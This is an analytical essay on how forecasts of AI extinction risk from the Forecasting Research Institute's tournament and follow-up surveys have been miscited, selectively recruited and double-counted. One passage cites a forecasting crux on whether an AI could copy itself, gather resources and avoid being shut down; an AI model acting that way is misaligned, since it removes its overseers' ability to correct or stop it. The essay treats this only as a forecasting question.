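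The corrected figures still favor concerned advocates in the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the superforecasters thought extinction from AI more likely than extinction from nuclear war. But the figures don't support the claim that the superforecasters agree with Ord. He put existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, so he thought AI a hundred times as likely to cause one, while the superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. An advocate who repeated the sentence would wrongly attribute Ord's judgment to the superforecasters.

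Another sentence instead understates the superforecasters' estimates by describing their probabilities for "AI risk" as 1% or lower. That is true of extinction but not of catastrophe, for which their median for 2100 was 2.13%.

### The wrong baseline for the 1%

A passage that Scott Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 1% they gave when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070. The wording ("we asked several conditional forecasting questions") suggests that FRI wrote it, and Alexander reproduced it along with Peter McCluskey's account. The matching baseline is 0.225%, the tournament median of those who answered the conditional question, and the two baselines give different multipliers:

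1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6

1 / 0.225 ≈ 4.4

The smaller multiplier makes the superforecasters' estimate look less sensitive to AGI than it was, which helps skeptics who say faster AI progress wouldn't change the superforecasters' minds much. The conditional estimate is 1% whichever multiplier is used, so someone who expects AGI soon and wants the superforecasters' estimate for that case can use the 1% directly.

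Alexander's article has other errors that don't change its conclusion. He gave the tournament's range for AI extinction as 0.3% to 5%, but the top should have been 3%, the experts' median. He described his revised estimate of 20% to 25% as still far from the top of that range, and the correct figure puts it even further away. He also reported Ord's total of about 16% as the chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's category is broader and his deadline later, so part of the gap that troubled Alexander comes from comparing estimates of different things.

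### Reference pages

You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in an online field guide with more than 8,500 others, shows how figures can become wrong when nobody checks them. It gives the experts' median for AI extinction as 3.9% instead of 3%, and the superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe as 2.31% instead of 2.13%. The second error looks like two transposed digits and is too small to matter. The first adds 72 million expected deaths and raises the ratio between the two groups' extinction medians from 7.9 to 10.3.

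TeddyW had given the same 3.9% in a July 2023 forum post that argued for deferring to the superforecasters. FRI's phrase "around 10 times" also fits 3.9% better than 3%. All three may come from an earlier version of the experts' median, though that wouldn't explain "around four times," and the match could be a coincidence. TeddyW's error weakened his case only for readers who took the experts seriously despite his advice.

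The field guide makes a more damaging mistake in describing the tournament as starting in 2023 and still going on. The forecasters stopped in October 2022 and have not updated since. If the guide were right, the superforecasters' 0.38% would be a current opinion from people who had watched several years of rapid progress in AI, and the concerned advocates could not complain that it is out of date. The guide therefore exaggerates the experts' worry and also removes a good reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate. Readers would have trouble checking this, because the first item in the guide's reading list is a 2023 working paper called *Comparing Forecasts of AI Doom*, which is not the title of FRI's report.

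General encyclopedias aren't much more reliable. One online encyclopedia's biography of Tetlock calls all 169 participants experts, though its next sentence separates them correctly. The error matters because the dispute over the figures depends on there having been two groups. The biography also gives the extinction threshold as 1,000 survivors, which is too low but makes no practical difference. It reports the median forecasts for catastrophe from all causes, with confidence intervals, but neither group's figure for AI.

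The same encyclopedia's article on "P(doom)," a nickname for the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of extinction, omits the tournament. It reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, and lists estimates by 39 individuals, including company heads, journalists and a video-game streamer. Only four of the 39 are clearly below the tournament experts' 3%. The omission favors the concerned side, whatever the editors intended, because the tournament would add two more low estimates, one of them from a group chosen for its forecasting record. The list does include Ord's 10%, the kind of one-person estimate that Karger and Tetlock had wanted to improve on.

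## Do the later studies count as separate evidence?

Several newer figures appear beside the tournament's 0.38% and 3%. One forum essay reports a superforecaster estimate of 0.12%, another discussion reports 0.15%, and experts in two later FRI studies put the risk near 20%. Agreement among several studies justifies more confidence than a single study only if they could easily have disagreed, and most of these share an institute, a question or even the same people.

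### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the format an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and the two sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer. FRI announced the findings in a March 2024 forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

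FRI recruited eleven "AI skeptics" from the XPT. All had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for well-argued forecasts and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI also sought eleven "AI concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

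The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. FRI counted both human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse," meaning annual world economic output below $1 trillion, or a world population below one million, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before it began, FRI asked the skeptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and look for "cruxes," meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change someone's estimate for 2100. Participants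 and staff produced about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four more careful treatment, at about an hour each.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Average at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

### What moved them and what didn't

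Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their estimates, not counting one who was only correcting a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

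Some readers of the XPT, including Scott Alexander in 2023, blamed its deadlock on too little discussion or on superforecasters who had never been properly exposed to the case for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Alexander but found moderate evidence against this explanation, since the skeptics had spent two working weeks on the project and both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well.

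Disagreement about the next few years also didn't account for most of the gap between the groups. The most useful question for narrowing it was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. FRI calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

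Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

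FRI also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. That is sensible, but it means eleven opinions from such a group provide less information than eleven formed separately.

### Why 0.12% isn't the superforecasters' estimate

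Superforecasters who had given 1% or more in the XPT, a quarter of the group, could not join the skeptics. The median of the other three quarters is at about the 37th percentile of the full group. Even if FRI had chosen skeptics from them at random, the skeptics' figure would have been below the full group's median of 0.38% before any discussion. Their actual figure, 0.12%, is almost identical to the 0.115% that FRI reported for the least concerned third of the whole tournament.

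Recruitment also raised the concerned group's median to 20%, nearly seven times the XPT experts' 3%. The follow-up's medians differ by a factor of about 167, compared with 7.9 in the tournament. The two groups' answers overlapped a good deal in the tournament, but in the follow-up the most worried skeptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%. FRI recruited two groups with widely different views to study their disagreement, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how far superforecasters and experts disagree in general.

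Alexander made a small version of the mistake when he covered the study on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, describing the skeptics as eleven superforecasters. Two of the eleven were domain experts, and one of them corrected him in the comments.

Many of the skeptics also considered AI risk a serious problem despite their low estimates. Another member of the group commented on Alexander's article that the skeptics broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was "frighteningly high," and that AI risk was serious and neglected. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. The skeptics' median for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years was 1%, roughly eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's figure for the same level of deaths was 32%.

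### "My P(doom) is 2.76%"

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, used the 0.12% as the view of superforecasters at large. He first estimated the chance of AI doom by 2040 from his own answers to eleven claims, such as whether powerful AI will arrive soon and whether anyone can align it. That gave 30.63%. He then multiplied by three factors:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0276.

The 0.75 stood for humanity's long record of surviving predicted dooms, the 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and governments, and the 0.2 for the superforecasters. Without the 0.2, the answer would have been 13.8%, five times higher. Robins wrote that nearly all the superforecasters in the study had landed among the skeptics, with an average of 0.12%. They were in that group because FRI had recruited them as skeptics, and the 0.12% is their median. Their average was almost four times higher.

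The right figure might not have changed his factor much, since 0.38% is also tiny beside 30%. FRI's selection of forecasters is a bigger problem, because it weakens his reply to the objection that the low number came from ignorance. He replied that the forecasters had reached it after long discussions with AI safety advocates. But they had given almost the same number before the discussions, and FRI had screened out the superforecasters who were already more worried. Those forecasters might have responded differently.

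There is also some double-counting inside the calculation. Robins reduced his estimate once because the world has a habit of carrying on, and again because superforecasters gave low numbers. But the follow-up's skeptics gave low numbers partly *because* they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. To that extent he applied one argument twice under two names. (He also multiplied the probability by factors meant for the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Applied to the odds, his three factors give 3.8%.)

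#### The argument over the definition

In a comment under the essay, a participant in the FRI study complained that people "routinely misinterpreted" the study. The participant wrote that the forecasters were asked about literal human extinction, while many people use "doom" more loosely. This participant put the chance of doom at 20% to 30% but literal extinction below 5%, and guessed that the skeptics' estimates would have risen since the spring of 2023.

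Another reader looked up the definition and replied that it included unrecoverable collapse. The reader also pointed out that FRI had sought out skeptical forecasters, so the result was weak evidence of what a random group of superforecasters would say.

The correction was accurate, but the participant's larger point still holds. If AI systems took permanent control and left a few million people alive in a functioning economy, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) definition would not count it. A commenter on FRI's post estimated that the definition captured only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. Josh Rosenberg's team replied that it had first wanted something closer to Toby Ord's broader concept but had struggled to write criteria that anyone could apply. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough.

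The 0.12% figure is low both because of who was recruited and because of which outcome they were asked about. Someone whose definition of "doom" includes a future in which humans survive without power can't use it as their own estimate, even after allowing for the recruitment.

#### Robins's second attempt

In his 2026 sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins called his earlier multiplication "completely wrong." He now starts from 42.22% and gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight in a simple average. He also replaced the 0.12% with 0.88%, the median estimate, from an FRI survey in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050.

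The new source is a clear improvement, though it makes almost no difference in this formula. Putting 0.12% back would lower Robins's answer only from 17.4% to 17.0%, because changes in a number so close to zero barely affect a simple average. Had he averaged the log-odds with the same weights, 0.88% would have given him about 4.9% and 0.12% about 1.5%. Robins mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically, and admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary.

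### The 0.15% figure

The 0.15% comes from a later survey of superforecasters. Its write-up also covers less dramatic questions, such as whether the world's energy consumption will double from one year to the next before 2045, which the superforecasters gave a 0.35% chance. In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter pointed out a footnote stating that the survey had asked participants for an "intuitive impression" of the extinction risk rather than a detailed forecast.

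The commenter didn't dismiss the number for that reason, and thought the superforecasters' other answers were roughly consistent with it. But a quick impression is likely to rely on what the person already had in mind, which for a superforecaster in 2025 could easily include the XPT's published 0.38% or 0.12%. The figure is reasonable evidence that superforecasters still gave low answers, but weak evidence that anyone had worked through the question again and reached the same answer.

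### What the studies share

All eleven skeptics in the follow-up came from the XPT, so their answers had already gone into its results. FRI's survey after the tournament also went back to the same participants. The three low medians come from progressively smaller selections from one pool of people, though they can look like a run of studies in which the risk keeps shrinking. They are 0.38% for all the superforecasters, 0.225% for those who answered the later survey and 0.12% for the skeptics, who included two domain experts.

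The high figures have a similar problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another FRI project, also paid for by Open Philanthropy, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's minds about AI extinction, and eight superforecasters then made forecasts on the resulting questions. The experts' average probability of extinction by 2100 was 17%. McCaslin and colleagues say that all their experts were highly concerned about AI and all their superforecasters relatively skeptical, so they can't separate the effects of forecasting skill from those of prior opinion. The experts' shared concern also weakens an advocate's case for citing the 17% and the follow-up's 20% as two studies in agreement.

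They also kept the XPT's 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction. Reusing a definition makes results comparable, but it carries over any distortion in the question. If people give numbers that are too high when asked for percentages, a second study that asks for percentages will repeat the error and appear to confirm the first.

The published medians can also influence later ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that the XPT's figures now serve as "a powerful anchor," much as Ord's estimate may have done for the XPT's own participants. The danger is greatest under reciprocal scoring, because participants who must predict what superforecasters think about AI extinction no longer have to work it out themselves, as they did before 2023. They can look up the 0.38% median and adjust it a little. Estimates could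 then draw closer together over the years without anyone learning more about AI, and outsiders might mistake the agreement for progress.

FRI published the XPT's medians in July 2023, after the follow-up had ended, so the skeptics can't have copied them from the report. But they had spent months in the tournament reading other people's forecasts.

### Counting one result three times

Bayes' rule shows how much double-counting can distort an estimate. A reader starts with some odds that AI will cause extinction and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if extinction is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds and a ratio above 1 raises them.

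Suppose a worried reader starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and decides that the superforecasters' low numbers justify multiplying those odds by 1/3. Doing this once gives odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6%. If the reader sees the 0.38%, 0.12% and 0.15% figures in three different articles and multiplies by 1/3 each time, the odds fall to 1 to 243, or 0.4%. The reader then agrees almost exactly with the XPT's superforecasters, without necessarily having learned anything after the first article.

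Repeated counting can raise an estimate as easily as lower it. Someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and gives the experts' high numbers a ratio of 3 moves to 2.9%. If they apply that ratio separately to the XPT's 3%, the 17% and the 20%, the odds become 27 to 99, or 21%, which would put them among the follow-up's concerned participants.

Real studies fall somewhere between complete repetition and complete independence. Suppose that the errors in any two of *k* studies have a correlation of *r*, that all the studies are equally reliable, that their errors follow a normal distribution and that they report the same result. Together they are then worth

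*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent studies. Three studies with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15. The reader raises the ratio to that power instead of cubing it.

| Correlation between the three studies' errors | Worth this many studies | Start at 10%, ratio 1/3 | Start at 1%, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete repetition) | 1 | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
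| 0 (complete independence) | 3 | 0.4% | 21% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for these studies. They come from the same institute, use similar questions and draw on an overlapping pool of forecasters, so the higher correlations in the table are easier to defend than the lower ones. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the three studies provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent studies.

The ratios of 1/3 and 3 are illustrations, and a reader who distrusts all long-range forecasts would choose ratios closer to 1. Counting the same evidence repeatedly would then add a smaller error per study, but the errors would still compound. Ten reports with a ratio of 0.8 each would lower the odds more than ninefold if the reader treated them all as separate evidence.

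### When another study does help

Alexander had already lowered his estimate after the XPT. When the follow-up appeared, he wrote, "I'm not going to keep updating on every new study." He was right not to update on the 0.12%, since the way participants were recruited guaranteed a low number. One of his readers objected to his attitude, because he had described the study as less than a resounding success when the skeptics weren't persuaded. If he would have counted a large rise in the skeptics' estimates as evidence for his side, he should count the lack of one as at least some evidence against it.

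Commenters on FRI's post debated the same issue. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, but not the follow-up, argued that the two results were stronger together. In the tournament, a fairly ordinary group of superforecasters had heard the case for concern and kept their estimates. Critics said they had needed more time and better opponents. FRI provided both in the follow-up, and the skeptics still didn't change their minds. A participant in the follow-up replied that FRI had chosen those people for disagreeing, so their resistance was unsurprising. One of the two domain experts on the skeptics' side took a middle position, saying that the study's design fixed the skeptics' starting number, but that they could still have risen by a few points if longer study had exposed flaws in their reasoning.

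The domain expert has the stronger argument. FRI's choice of participants roughly fixed the skeptics' initial forecasts but not their final ones, so the study does provide information about persuasion. It weakens the explanation that superforecasters gave low numbers only because they hadn't spent long enough on the arguments. It is harder to judge how far this applies to the superforecasters FRI left out, because they were more worried at the start and perhaps easier to persuade. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth over the eight weeks, mostly for reasons unconnected with the skeptics, so the study is also some evidence that the skeptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group.

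A new survey adds more evidence when its organizers recruit people without regard to their opinions, or when enough has happened since the last one for opinions to have changed. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a version of the XPT's question about AI catastrophe. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The superforecasters' medians below are the ones Robins quotes in his sequel.

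| Probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 have barely changed. That could mean that nearly four years of AI progress didn't change their view, or that they remembered the old medians. Their answer for 2030 is ten times higher, even though little more than half of the original period remained, so they weren't only repeating old numbers. The experts' medians for 2100 are below the XPT's 12% in both scenarios. That fits the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts, but the comparison is rough because LEAP's scenarios set conditions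 that the XPT didn't.

Surveying the XPT's eleven former skeptics again would add almost nothing to what they said about AI in 2023, but it would show whether their estimates have risen, as the participant who commented on Robins's essay said. Recruitment couldn't explain a change, because the people would be the same.

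## Has anything since 2022 shown which group was closer?

One purpose of the XPT was to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well also tend to hold a particular view about extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, so FRI could begin to answer that question. (FRI presumably counts each deadline as a separate question.) It published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that September.

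### The result over all 38 questions

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters with experts forecasting in their own field and found the two almost equally accurate. Its summary of the assessment, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups at 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

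Individual forecasters did not beat two formulas that involve no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the step from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula.

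The gain from taking medians is mildly reassuring about the headline figures, which are also medians. But a median only reduces errors that point in different directions, so a mistake shared by nearly everyone in a group will remain.

A tie was also likely on questions like these. When everybody gives a low probability to a nuclear attack and none occurs, everybody scores well. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its dangers. The questions that have resolved are therefore mostly ones on which the two groups disagreed less.

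The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

### The AI questions

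The experts were closer on AI. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems: MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

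| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Neither group did well. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have beaten both.

The four results favor the experts, but how strongly depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts', which favors the experts by a factor of 65. But faster progress in language models probably explains most of the four results, so they were far from independent. If they count as a single question, the factor falls to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. The samples may also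 have been small, since FRI gave each participant only some of the short-run questions. Hadshar lists only five domain experts for one of these, about artificial general intelligence.

The climate results suggest another reason for caution. Specialists in climate technology and in AI both expected faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did. If specialists are generally more optimistic about the pace of their own field, how accurate they look will depend on whether the field moves quickly or slowly, regardless of how much they know.

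There is some outside evidence on AI, however. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had been collecting forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores since 2021. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he compared forecasts from several groups, including the XPT's participants, with the June 2023 results, two years before FRI did its own check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from his experiment that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

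*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites Steinhardt for nearly the opposite ranking, that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters. But Steinhardt's own remark about experts in the first year was that those he had talked to, himself included, "anecdotally" also guessed too low. That doesn't establish which group was worse, though the survey also cites a second author and may have taken the ranking from there. FRI's figures agree with the 2026 review.

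People don't always underestimate AI progress. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, checked the forecasts from a later survey about five benchmarks. The median forecasts were basically right for a test of research engineering and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close for two others. Only the forecast for a cybersecurity test was far too low, by 20 percentage points. Epoch attributed this partly to respondents judging by how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. That fits FRI's finding that forecasts made by extending trends were hard to beat.

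### Accuracy and worry

FRI then divided the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

FRI has now measured how well participants predicted real events, and the more accurate ones were no less worried about AI than the rest. This somewhat weakens the skeptics' most promising evidence from inside the tournament, which was that people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. A reciprocal score measures how well someone predicts other people's forecasts.

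Concerned advocates also can't use these results to argue that people who understand AI progress better are better judges of its danger. The AI experts were closer than the superforecasters on the four AI questions and more worried about extinction, but the two groups differed in many other ways, including how many of their members had links to effective altruism. If accuracy led people to worry, the more accurate individuals should have been more worried, and they weren't.

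The measure covers all 38 questions, so a connection between worry and skill on the AI questions alone could still exist. A weak connection of any kind would also be hard to detect. With at most 169 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Luck makes the true one look smaller. Suppose that forecasting skill and worry really have a correlation of 0.3, but that skill explains only a quarter of the variation in people's scores. The observed correlation would then be about

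0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15,

which FRI could easily have missed. Still, anyone who claims that accurate forecasters are on their side now needs evidence from somewhere else.

### Why a missed benchmark doesn't refute 0.38%

An extinction forecast depends on how soon the forecaster expects AI to become very powerful and what they expect to happen once it does. The resolved questions bear only on the first. FRI's survey after the tournament asked about the two separately, so its results can show where the groups disagreed.

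Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in that survey gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the median AI expert 20%. The experts' figure is only 1.5 times the superforecasters'. Their estimates of extinction if AGI does arrive by then, 1% and 6%, differ by a factor of 6. Multiplying the two steps gives

0.13 × 1% = 0.13%

0.20 × 6% = 1.2%,

which is 9 times as high for the experts and close to the gap between the groups' actual forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of that gap comes from the second step. (The 13% and 20% also remove much of the inconsistency in the groups' forecasts, since both are low enough to fit their overall extinction estimates.)

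If the superforecasters had only underestimated the speed of AI progress, correcting that would not raise their figure much. Using the experts' 20% would raise it from 0.13% to 0.2%, and treating AGI by 2070 as certain would raise it to 1%. Someone who thinks the true figure is 20% has to argue that the superforecasters were wrong about what powerful AI will do, and a score on a mathematics test is not evidence about that.

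Faster progress might also make the second step more dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare. Panelists in FRI's newer surveys agree on this even when they disagree about almost everything else. Their median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if progress up to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by five would give 1.9%, which is still below the experts' 3%. Even that correction is too large, since the 2022 forecasts must already have included some chance of rapid progress.

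Scott Alexander raises a more serious worry in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for the present case. This has worked in every other field, but for AI it has produced estimates that were too low year after year. Alexander's latest example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He asks whether the same flaw "contaminates" forecasters' thinking about how to reduce existential risk.

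Some of the experts he consulted doubt that there is a flaw. An event with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty, and AI abilities tend to advance together, so the misses since 2022 may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the usual method does fail for AI, and that it works better to reason from a big idea such as "scaling laws," the regular improvement of AI systems as they grow.

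If the method is at fault, the 0.38% deserves less trust, because the superforecasters reached it in much the same way. They doubted that recent gains would continue, and the 2023 skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. But assuming slow change served forecasters well on most of the 38 questions, where a formula that predicted no change beat the typical individual. AI benchmark scores were rising steeply, and forecasters should have extended that trend. Human extinction has no trend to extend, so nobody can say whether it is more like the benchmarks or the questions where assuming slow change worked.

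### Quoting the assessment

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcements differ in emphasis. Its newsletter says in a heading that AI progress was underestimated "especially" by superforecasters, and gives both groups' probabilities. Its short post on the Effective Altruism Forum reports overall parity between the groups and says that both underestimated AI progress, but doesn't mention that the superforecasters did so by more. The post attracted no comments, though readers had argued at length under the 2023 announcement of the medians.

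Accounts for a wider public have reported the forecasters' failures but not that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Vox's headline said the forecasters "were all wrong," although both groups were well ahead of the public. In its entry on the tournament, You On AI says that both groups "radically underestimated" progress, but as evidence it gives only the superforecasters' 9.7% and omits the experts' 24.6% for the same events. The entry then puts the 9.7% next to the extinction figures it had already miscopied, which makes the low forecast of extinction look like part of the same failure.

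*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further in the same direction, though it relies on Steinhardt's contests rather than on FRI's assessment. It argues that unpredictability amplifies every category of AI risk, because governments and companies plan around forecasts that keep underestimating progress. This is a fair argument about planning, but it doesn't establish that extinction is more likely than forecasters think, since a technology can progress faster than expected and still turn out to be controllable.

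A skeptic could quote the assessment just as selectively by reporting that superforecasters matched the experts and leaving out AI, the one subject in dispute. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting avoids both selective readings. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, so that people know whose long-range forecasts to weight more heavily. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, which FRI's correlations don't support for extinction.

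### What FRI has asked since

In 2023, Hadshar wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to run the tournament again. FRI has since mainly used LEAP, which it launched in June 2025 and intends to continue for three years. LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters in that wave expected AGI in 2047, three years before the experts did, although they had previously expected it later than the experts.

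Both dates are for AGI defined as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, each group's median is the year by which its conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts their unconditional median around 2057.

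FRI also asked for the year when more than half of LEAP's panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could differ from the year when it does. Critics objected to how FRI had presented answers to a similar earlier question about what other panelists would say. In the discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, one of them thanked FRI for revising both the report and the post.

Compared with 2022, the superforecasters have moved a long way:

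| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022: median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Survey after the XPT: chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| LEAP, 2026: median date of AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |

To count as advanced AI in the XPT, a system had to pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. LEAP requires more. The experts' 2046 forecast in the XPT also came from only nine people, so their apparent move from 2046 to 2050 means little. The superforecasters now expect AI to meet LEAP's harder standard 13 years earlier than they had expected it to meet the XPT's easier one.

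The superforecasters' 2026 answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (80% of 50%), three times the chance they gave for 2070 in the earlier survey. The earlier definition was stricter in one respect, because it required AI that could fully replace human labor, and some of the respondents were different. Even so, if the superforecasters saw AGI as the main route to disaster, their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 should have risen by a similar factor, but it went from 2.13% to 2.4%.

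Either they think AGI is less dangerous than they used to, or their estimate of catastrophe never depended much on when AGI would arrive, or they haven't worked out what their new dates imply. Alexander describes a similar problem with the AI programs that now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. When told to assume that AI will advance quickly, these programs raise all their AI-related estimates without really working out the consequences.

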